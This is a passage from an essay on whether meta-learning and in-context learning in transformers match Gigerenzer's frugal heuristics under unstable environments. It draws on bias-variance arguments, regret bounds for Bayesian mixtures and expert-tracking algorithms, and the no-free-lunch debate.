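This insensitivity to small accidents in the data is the main statistical argument for heuristics. Gigerenzer and Brighton base it on a standard formula for a method's average prediction error:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction over all the samples it might have received. Variance measures how much its predictions differ between samples. No method can remove the noise.

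Suppose a film's quality depends on two independent cues with true weights of 1.2 and 0.8, and that both the cues and the noise are normally distributed with a variance of 1. A rule that gives each cue a weight of 1 has a squared bias of 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, and no variance. Least squares has no bias, but its variance after n observations is 2/(n − 3), which is 0.29 after 10 observations and falls to 0.08 after 28. With fewer than 28 observations, the fixed weights predict better than the estimated ones.

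The example also connects scarce data with change. If the two weights swap, the fixed rule's error stays at 0.08, while the old weights, even if estimated perfectly, now have an error of 0.32. A predictor that starts again after the swap has only a small sample. (The fixed rule does depend on both cues keeping their direction.)

Real data sets often favour heuristics too. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe 20 comparisons on tasks such as predicting which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression fitted the known cases best, but on average both heuristics predicted new cases more accurately. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods.

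To find out why, they compared take-the-best with a version that allows for dependencies between cues when ordering them. Nearly all the difference in error came from variance. Take-the-best did not always have the lower variance, and it lost in one artificial environment despite having no bias there. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, report a similar exception on real data. Their version of the heuristic beat logistic regression on three data sets, but on a fourth, about car mileage, regression did better with all but the smallest training set.

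The variance argument applies to how strongly a method's predictions respond to the new sample, however complex the method is. A transformer may have millions of weights, but if training on earlier tasks has fixed them, they do not vary with the ten examples in its context. Its learned prior can reduce variance as a heuristic's restricted form does. In the earlier regression example, a prior that favoured slopes near zero kept the Bayesian estimate from following a single data point as closely as least squares did.

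### Heuristics that emerge from training

Binz and colleagues tested whether meta-learning would produce the heuristics themselves. They trained recurrent networks on randomly generated tasks, each with ten choices between two options. Every option had four numerical attributes, and after each choice the network received feedback on which option was better. The attributes' true weights stayed fixed within a task and changed between tasks. The network estimated the four weights from the choices so far and used these estimates to make the next choice.

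There were three kinds of environment. In one, the attributes always appeared in order of importance. In another, higher values were always better. In the third, the network knew neither the ranking nor the directions. A separate network learned each environment by minimising

prediction loss + β × description length,

where description length is the number of bits needed to specify the network's own weights. A larger β forces the network to manage with fewer connections.

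The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, was calculated from a network's estimated attribute weights to see which rule the network had learned. With four attributes, the coefficient is 0 if all the weights are equal and 0.75 if only one attribute has a nonzero weight. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.25.

With β at 0.01, the network given the ranking came close to the maximum, so it based its choices on a single attribute. The network given the directions stayed near 0, which means it weighted the attributes about equally. The third network's values covered the whole range, as expected from a weighted combination that differs from task to task.

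Without the complexity limit, the networks leaned towards heuristics only in their early choices. As feedback accumulated, the network that knew the ranking based many of its choices on several attributes, while the one that knew the directions weighted its attributes less equally. Experience of the environment was therefore not enough to produce a lasting heuristic. This weakens the analogy with language models, whose developers do not normally penalise description length. The bias towards simple solutions that Wurgaft and colleagues propose might have a similar but weaker effect.

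### The comparison with people

Binz and colleagues then gave the same kind of task to students, who had to predict which of two aliens would win a sports competition. Each student did 30 tasks of ten choices.

| What the students knew | Students | Best account of their choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of four attributes | 28 | Single cue, for 23 |
| Directions of four attributes | 24 | Equal weighting, for all 24 |
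| Neither, with two attributes | 27 | Complexity-limited network, for 22 |

The third experiment originally used four attributes too, but many students did little better than chance. In the first two experiments, the researchers initially left the network out of the comparison because its predictions overlapped with the heuristic's. When they added the network, it explained the pooled choices better than the heuristic. In the second experiment, this was because students already chose well on the first trial, before any feedback, when the equal-weighting rule gave no basis for choosing.

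The agreement is impressive, especially because the model had predicted which heuristic people would use in each condition. Critics had complained that, without such predictions, the heuristics programme could explain any behaviour afterwards by picking a suitable rule. However, one rival in the comparison, the "ideal observer", which weighs all the attributes, was at a disadvantage because it did not use the information about ranking or directions that the students had received.

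The experiments also made the task easier in two ways that matter for an unstable world. The researchers supplied the ranking, which a user of take-the-best would normally have to learn, and they told students when a new task began. The weights never changed within a task. The experiments therefore tested adaptation to a new environment from little data, but not whether people or networks would notice a change.

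Limits on complexity may also explain why people differ. In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) trained networks to choose between two slot machines. By varying the strength of a similar limit, they obtained a range of strategies much like that of 44 human players. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026) studied how people carry experience from one task to later ones. A meta-learner that kept only a rough summary of what the tasks had in common explained people's choices better than one that used all the information.

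### Training on realistic tasks

In these experiments, the researchers designed the environments themselves. For environments closer to everyday life, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, used Claude 2 to generate classification tasks and their data. They generated about 10,000 tasks for each of three feature counts. One task was to classify food as healthy or unhealthy from its sodium, fat and protein. The generated tasks resembled 28 real data sets in several ways. For example, a simple statistical model was only about 75% accurate on both, and usually only a few features mattered.

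They trained a small transformer on these tasks, froze its weights and tested it on classic experiments in which people learn categories from examples. They call this approach ecologically rational meta-learned inference. In one experiment with six types of category, the transformer's learning curves had a mean squared difference of 0.03 from people's, compared with 0.26 for the same kind of network trained on artificial linear tasks. In a replication with four of the types, the transformer best fit an estimated 43% of participants, barely more than the 41% best fit by an older model.

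Human-like learning is not necessarily frugal. In another experiment, both people and the transformer came to rely more on comparing each new item with remembered examples. That strategy uses a lot of stored information, whereas take-the-best ignores most of what is available. The transformer also learned faster than people in a third experiment, showing human-like generalisation after two blocks of trials, while people needed 16 or more. The researchers suggest that adding limits on computation might narrow this gap.

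The training tasks also helped on real data. With 30 labelled examples from each of 23 data sets, the transformer's accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 70.5% for TabPFN, a difference within the margin of error. The transformer was 3.5 points better than a network of the same size trained on tasks from random neural networks, and 10 points better than one trained on linear tasks. A prior that suits the environment therefore helps when data are scarce, which is also the statistical argument for heuristics. The comparison did not include take-the-best or equal weighting.

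Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, extended the approach to 15 experiments, including the choices between aliens. They again trained a separate network for each condition, this time without a complexity limit. The average Gini coefficients on the tenth choice were 0.34 with a known ranking, 0.07 with known directions and 0.18 with neither.

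They describe the first result as one-reason decision-making, but 0.34 is less than half the maximum. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would give 0.38. With yes-or-no cues, those weights always lead to the same choice as take-the-best, because the later cues combined never outweigh an earlier one. But the aliens' attributes were numerical, so a large difference in a minor attribute could still decide the choice. The result fits the earlier finding that, without a complexity limit, networks only lean towards a single cue.

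### Choosing from the toolbox

Gigerenzer describes the mind as having an adaptive toolbox, a collection of heuristics from which a person picks one that suits the environment. The networks in the alien experiments don't need to make this kind of selection, because each was trained for a single condition. In-context algorithm selection, where one frozen model selects a method based on the examples it is given, is closer to the toolbox.

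Bai and colleagues proved in 2023 that a transformer with suitable weights can run several standard methods, including least squares and ridge regression, and choose between them based on the data in its context. One way is to fit each method to some of the examples and use whichever best predicts the rest. Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformers nearly matched specialists on both 20-input and two-input functions, as if they had learned to make such a choice. With a two-input function, the model in effect learned from the context that it could ignore most of the inputs.

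Choosing among models or heuristics itself requires data. *Learning to Infer* (2026) bounds the probability that a particular network picks the wrong statistical model after n observations. Apart from a logarithmic factor and an allowance for models too similar to tell apart, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The bound is therefore weakest just after a change, when there are few new observations. A person choosing from a toolbox of heuristics has the same problem, and the students avoided it only because the researchers had told them the ranking or the directions. A Bayesian mixture can reduce the problem because it does not have to commit to one model early.

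A person can also learn a newly invented heuristic from a sentence or two, whereas a transformer's methods come from its training. Yadlowsky and colleagues' models became erratic on functions that combined two families of functions seen in training.

### Who pays for frugality

A network that makes the same choices as a single-cue rule still does not save the same effort. Take-the-best stops the search once it has an answer, so it can skip cues that take effort to obtain. The complexity-limited network receives all four attributes and then gives three of them almost no weight.

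Heuristics also take far less information to specify than transformers. Peltola and colleagues point out that take-the-best's only parameters are the order and directions of the cues. With eight cues there are 8! × 2⁸ settings, or about 10 million, so 24 bits are enough to specify one. Jagadish and colleagues' 2024 transformer is tiny, but a rough calculation from its dimensions gives about 300,000 weights.

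A short specification is easier to inspect and repair. If fake reviews flood the film website, someone using take-the-best can move the rating to the bottom of the list of cues. Binz and colleagues had to train their networks and then analyse the weights the networks produced to discover what they were doing.

Gigerenzer and Peter Todd had earlier objected to explaining heuristics as the best use of limited resources, because working out the best point at which to stop searching can take as much computation as solving the whole problem. Binz and colleagues reply that most of the computation happens earlier, during meta-learning, and that using the result takes little. In people, evolution or past experience may have done this optimisation, much as evolution can produce an inherited ability to learn. The students improved within tasks but not from one task to the next, which suggests that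 they had acquired their strategies before the experiment.

Gigerenzer's own examples support this reply. A fielder can catch a high ball by fixing their gaze on it and adjusting their running speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. The fielder can ignore wind, spin and distance, but must already be able to track a moving object while running. In a passage that Binz and colleagues quote, Gigerenzer writes that heuristics "exploit evolved capacities that come for free". They are free to the fielder because they have already evolved.

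The reply works well for a small network that is cheap to run, but less well for a large language model, which is expensive to train and can be expensive to use, as the ARC-AGI-3 runs showed. Costly training also doesn't make the resulting procedure easier to inspect.

In one sense, in-context learning adapts as frugal heuristics do, because both have a bias that suits a family of environments and so can predict well from a small sample. The evidence that in-context learning also ignores information as heuristics do comes from small networks trained under an explicit limit on complexity. When Jagadish and colleagues gave Claude 2 the category tasks directly, it quickly reached near-perfect accuracy on most of them but resembled people less than the small transformer did.

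## Whether meta-learning only moves the stability assumption

A defender of Gigerenzer can accept most of the experimental results and still object as follows:

1. Guarantees for meta-learning assume that new tasks come from the training distribution of tasks.
2. An unstable world need not keep to that distribution.
3. Meta-learning therefore still needs a stable world, and has only moved the assumption up a level, from the data to the supply of tasks.

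The first step is true of the best-known guarantees, but not of all guarantees. The second is hard to deny. Whether the third follows depends on how much a predictor loses when the tasks change, which we can calculate for log loss.

### Baxter's task distribution

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) gave the assumption its standard form. A task is a distribution P over input-label pairs, and a second distribution, Q, determines which tasks occur. Baxter uses "environment" for the whole supply of tasks rather than a single task. The learner receives examples from many tasks drawn from Q, then chooses a restricted set of candidate functions, such as all classifiers that use certain features. If this set contains an accurate function for most tasks, the learner can learn a new task from few examples because it has fewer candidates to search. In handwriting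 recognition, for example, removing small rotations first helps with every character.

Baxter proves that if the chosen set works well on enough training tasks, it will probably also contain good solutions to new tasks from Q. For losses between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 130,000 training tasks even in the simplest case, though this is a worst-case figure. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020) also describes a Bayesian version, which makes the same assumption about related tasks.

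The guarantee is about the average loss over tasks drawn from Q and, as Baxter writes, "does not rule out really bad performance on some tasks". If the average loss is 0.02, tasks with a loss of 0.2 or more can have a probability of up to 10% under Q. If most new tasks come to be of that kind, the theorem still holds for Q but gives no useful limit on the average loss on the new tasks.

Later researchers have criticised the assumption. Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, give the example of a health app trained on one population and used on another. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calls it "obviously a strong limitation" that environments must be independent draws from one distribution. A robot's actions affect which situations it meets next, and a recommendation system changes how its future users behave. Arjovsky finds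 the assumption more plausible for data that different hospitals collected independently.

He also points out that a learner may have millions of examples but very few environments. Google Flu Trends had 50 million search terms to choose from, but its training data covered only a few flu seasons.

### The price of an unlikely environment

For the Bayesian mixture, we can calculate what a change in the frequency of tasks costs. The mixture gives a sequence x the probability ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) τ(x). No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

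ξ(x) ≥ ψ(τ) τ(x).

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

loss of ξ on x ≤ loss of τ on x + log₂ [1/ψ(τ)].

If τ is the true environment, the mixture's total regret is therefore at most log₂ (1/ψ) bits, where ψ is τ's weight in training. This bound is 1 bit for a weight of one half and about 20 bits for a weight of one in a million. It applies to the whole sequence, however long, and 20 bits over 1,000 symbols is 0.02 bits per symbol.

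A stored answer has no such limit. A predictor that always forecasts 80% heads loses 1.2 more bits per toss than necessary on a coin with a 20% chance of heads. Its excess loss passes 20 bits at the 17th toss and keeps growing at the same rate.

The mixture also performs well when task frequencies in training are very different from those in use. Suppose an environment produced one training sequence in a million but produces half the sequences in use. A mixture with the correct weights would do better by at most 19 bits per sequence. By contrast, Baxter's kind of guarantee multiplies the loss by the change in frequency. If some tasks become up to 50 times more common, an average loss of 0.02 could rise to 1, whereas the mixture's total log loss would rise by at most log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits per sequence.

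Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, emphasise that bounds of this type make no assumption about how the data arise. The bounds hold for every sequence, even one chosen by an adversary. The weights need not represent anyone's beliefs or anything else, which partly answers Gigerenzer's claim that no probability distribution is meaningful under uncertainty. However, the bounds still need a list that contains a good predictor.

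If an environment has a weight of zero, the bound is infinite. For example, if the bag holds only 0.8 and 0.2 coins but the actual coin is fair, the mixture loses about 0.32 bits per toss more than necessary in the long run, and the total excess loss grows without limit. Trained models sometimes succeed outside their support, but this argument is no reason to expect it.

A weight of zero does no harm, however, if close neighbours together have positive weight. For example, if a coin's bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, each exact bias has a weight of zero. The mixture's regret after n tosses is still at most log₂(n + 1), or about 10 bits after 1,000 tosses, because nearby biases give almost the same forecasts.

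The calculation has two further limits. First, it applies to the exact mixture, which a trained network may not approximate well for rare tasks. Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformers failed on wave frequencies that made up at most one in ten million training sequences, although an ideal mixture would have needed only about 23 bits of evidence to overcome that rarity.

Second, a loss of 20 bits can be large. If each environment lasts only ten tosses, it comes to 2 bits per toss, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. The loss may also come all at once, when something happens that the predictor gave a one-in-a-million chance. For the parent in Gigerenzer's crocodile example, one such mistake matters more than a good average.

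### The price of a wrong hazard rate

If the environment can change during a sequence, each possible pattern of changes acts like a separate environment with its own weight. Suppose the true hazard rate is h and the predictor assumes g. Over n steps, a pattern with s swaps has a probability proportional to hˢ(1 − h)ⁿ⁻ˢ, while the predictor gives it a weight proportional to gˢ(1 − g)ⁿ⁻ˢ. On average there are hn swaps, so the average logarithm of the ratio between the two is n times

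D = h log₂ (h/g) + (1 − h) log₂ [(1 − h)/(1 − g)].

D is an upper bound on the extra loss per step. It would be the exact extra loss if the predictor had to forecast the swaps as well as the tosses. But the predictor forecasts only the tosses, which reveal the swaps imperfectly, and this can only reduce the difference between the two sets of forecasts.

| True hazard rate | Assumed hazard rate | Highest cost per step | Highest cost over 1,000 steps |
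|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.21 bits | 208 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.10 bits | 103 bits |
| 0.1 | 0 | No limit | No limit |

Koolen and de Rooij give a version for arbitrary data that replaces the true rate with the best rate in hindsight. This version is originally due to Monteleoni and Jaakkola.

The extra loss reaches this limit if one coin always lands heads, the other always lands tails and each swap brings in the other coin, because every swap is then visible. It is much lower if the coins are similar. With biases of 0.55 and 0.45, every forecast lies between those two values, so the extra loss cannot exceed 0.03 bits per toss.

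In this example, the maximum extra loss from expecting too little change is twice that from expecting too much. This gives some support to Gigerenzer's preference for recent data when the rate of change is unknown. More importantly, the extra loss from misjudging the rate of change grows with the length of the sequence, whereas the extra loss from an unlikely environment does not. A predictor can recover from wrong assumptions about which coins are common, but wrong assumptions about how coins change can increase its loss at every step.

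The remedy is to treat the hazard rate as unknown too. Koolen and de Rooij describe a method by Volf and Willems that averages over all possible rates. Over t steps, it loses at most 1 + ½ log₂ t bits more than the best fixed rate. For 1,000 steps this is about 6 bits, far less than the 208 in the table. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, similarly finds that tuning the rate automatically adds no more loss than estimating the bias of a single coin.

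This remedy moves the stability assumption up another level, because the method now assumes that the rate of change stays roughly constant. If changes come in clusters, with long quiet periods between them, its estimate settles near an average that is too low for the clusters and too high for the quiet periods. Koolen and de Rooij describe another model that handles clusters by making the chance of a change depend on the time since the last one.

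### Guarantees that assume no distribution

The weights in a mixture can belong to any forecasting methods, which this literature calls experts. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, wanted a predictor that does well when different experts are best at different times. Their Fixed Share algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to the latest outcome, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
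2. Take a fraction α of every weight and share the total equally among all the experts.

The second step keeps every expert's weight high enough to recover. For log loss, Fixed Share is the same as Bayesian prediction with a hazard rate of α.

Now divide a sequence of t steps into m segments and, with hindsight, choose the best of k experts for each segment. If α equals the frequency of switches in this division, Fixed Share's extra loss is at most

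m log₂ k + (t − 1) H,

where H is the entropy of the switching frequency. The first term is the cost of naming an expert for each segment, and the second is the cost of saying when the switches happen. For ten experts, 1,000 steps and four switches, the bound is 54 bits, or 0.05 bits per step.

This result does not assume a distribution of tasks, so the first step of the objection does not apply to it. However, the result is useful only with some stability, when switches are rare. With 100 switches instead of four, the bound rises to 0.8 bits per step. For a sequence of coin tosses, that is hardly better than the 1 bit from always forecasting 50%. The bound is also of little use if all the experts are bad. The guarantees are weaker for other measures of loss, such as the number of wrong guesses, and the extra loss can grow with the square root of the number of steps.

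Change is cheaper if old environments return. Bousquet and Warmuth, in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, consider a case where the best expert always comes from a small group. With a million experts of which only three are ever best, identifying those three costs 57 bits once. Each new segment then costs 1.6 bits instead of 20. (Their bound charges twice for the timing of the switches, so recurrence reduces the total only if the original pool is large.)

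These results compare forecasts on the data that actually occurred, so they don't fully answer Arjovsky's point about actions. A recommendation system could forecast its users' clicks almost as well as the best expert, even though a different system would have led them to behave differently.

The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn have applied related results to Gigerenzer's adaptive toolbox. In what they call meta-induction, a person weights whatever methods are available by their past success. One such strategy does at least as well in the long run as the best available method, even in a changing environment, and its short-run losses are small. Schurz and Thorn accept that no strategy is best everywhere, which they call the revenge of ecological rationality. A frugal rule can beat meta-induction in an environment that suits the rule, but it lacks meta-induction's general guarantee.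 That guarantee is relative to the best single method over the whole record, so it is weak if every method works only some of the time.

A predictor could also combine the two sides of this debate by mixing a transformer with Gigerenzer's recency heuristic for flu, restated as a probability forecast. A mixture that gives each a weight of one half has a total log loss at most 1 bit higher than that of the better one.

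### Broader training

The obvious reply to the objection is to train on more kinds of environment. For an ideal mixture, this adds very little loss. Doubling the number of equally weighted environments raises the bound by 1 bit per sequence, and going from a thousand to a million raises it by about 10 bits. Most of the extra loss occurs at the start of a sequence, which fits the finding by Goddard and colleagues that specialised models did better on short contexts from their own training range.

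Breadth has a greater downside for a learner with limited data. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) bounds the gap between a meta-learner's training loss and its loss on tasks from a different distribution. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound includes a term of √(D/2), where D is the divergence between the training data and the test data, measured with natural logarithms. A divergence of 0.02 adds 0.1 to the bound, and training on more tasks from the same distribution does not reduce this term.

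Liu also considers training on a broad range of tasks and testing on a few of them. Adding training tasks that are only weakly related to the test tasks brings limited benefit and can make the bound worse, though a worse bound does not prove that the learner performs worse. Task variety helped a great deal in the sphere experiments, but all those tasks were linear functions of the same inputs.

Nobody can sample tasks from the future, however broad the training is. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction for inputs. If the test inputs are of the same kinds as in training but occur with different frequencies, general guarantees are available as long as the change in frequency is bounded. Generalizing to inputs that never occurred in training requires some assumption about structure.

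Their own method expresses a new input as a familiar input plus a familiar difference. Suppose the training inputs run from 0 to 10 and the test input is 12. The method can treat 12 as 9 plus 3, both of which occurred in training, though never together. Its predictions are accurate if the function combines the two parts simply enough. The learner can then go beyond its training inputs, but only by assuming that the same structure holds there.

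### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems give a more radical version of the objection. For example, if every sequence of heads and tails of a given length is equally likely, the next toss is heads with probability one half, whatever came before. Recency, take-the-best and a meta-trained transformer would all be right half the time, and no predictor could get its average loss below 1 bit per toss.

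El Bouchattaoui (2020), in *Meta-Learning and Representation Learner*, replies that the theorem does not apply to meta-learning because real tasks do not all occur equally often. This reply is insufficient because, as Wolpert stresses, his results are not limited to the uniform case. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, the first does better on as many distributions over problems as the second does. The world must therefore have patterns that suit the learner, not just any patterns.

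Wolpert has made this argument against Schurz. It is consistent with the bounds for expert tracking, because those bounds compare a predictor with its experts. In a world without patterns, all the experts do badly, so a predictor almost as good as the best of them does badly too.

Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald object that the sceptical reading of the theorems treats a learning algorithm as purely data-driven, with a hidden bias that needs its own justification. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that states the assumptions. We can justify such an algorithm relative to its model by showing that the algorithm will do well if the model contains a good predictor. The bound of log₂(1/ψ) is a justification of this kind.

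Their answer fits textbook statistics better than it fits a trained transformer. A statistician can state the model and replace it when it fails, but training builds a transformer's model into its weights, where users cannot easily read or replace it.

### Heuristics and evolved minds

Frugal heuristics also work only if something stays the same. Guessing that the last outcome will repeat works well for a process that repeats 90% of the time. If the process starts to repeat only 10% of the time, the rule is right only 10% of the time and does not adapt. A mixture over all possible rates of repetition would handle either process with a regret of at most 10 bits over 1,000 steps. Similarly, take-the-best relies on its cues keeping their order and directions.

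People can drop a heuristic that keeps failing, but they are then choosing among heuristics by past results, which helps only if those results indicate what will work next.

A heuristic's assumption can still be weaker than a transformer's in some respects. If the number of flu cases jumps to a level never recorded before and stays there, the recency heuristic is wrong for one week and then right again, because it doesn't need a list of possible levels. Naim and colleagues' transformers made large errors on straight lines steeper than those in training. But recency fails on a process that alternates, which a transformer trained on a suitable mixture learns easily, so neither approach works in all the environments where the other does.

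Evolution relies on recurrence too. In Stephens's theory, learning is an advantage only if conditions stay predictable within a lifetime. The fielder's gaze rule depends on balls continuing to fall as they did when the relevant abilities evolved. Even the parent's reaction to a single crocodile attack makes sense only because the crocodile is likely to still be nearby.

### Relocating an assumption and weakening it

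Meta-learning does more than move the stability assumption. In the coin examples, the new assumption can hold even when the old one fails. The table lists what must stay fixed at each level for a sequence of 1,000 tosses from coins with biases of 0.8 and 0.2. In the last two rows, the coins swap ten times.

| What must stay fixed | What may vary | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|
| The 0.8 coin | Nothing | 0 bits |
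| The bag of two coins | Which coin is in play | 1 bit |
| The bag and a hazard rate of 0.01 | The coin and the times of the swaps | 82 bits |
| The bag and a constant hazard rate | The coin, the times and the rate | 88 bits |

Each row allows everything the row above it allows and more, so the assumption weakens at each level. The added loss is limited. By comparison, a predictor that had stored the 0.8 coin would lose about 600 bits if the other coin were used half the time.

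But every row keeps the bag fixed. Suppose we replace the coin with a machine that produces heads on every third toss. Even a mixture over coins of every possible bias would end up predicting heads with probability one third. It would lose 0.92 bits per toss on a sequence that someone who knew the pattern could predict perfectly. Adding more levels of uncertainty about coins would not help. For changes like this, the critic is right that meta-learning needs the same kind of luck as any other method.

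How often a change is new in this sense depends partly on how much of the past the training data covers. Nothing in Google's training data matched the October peak of the 2009 swine flu outbreak, but the 1957 pandemic had also peaked in October in the United States. A predictor trained on a century of flu records could have given an autumn pandemic a small probability instead of none.
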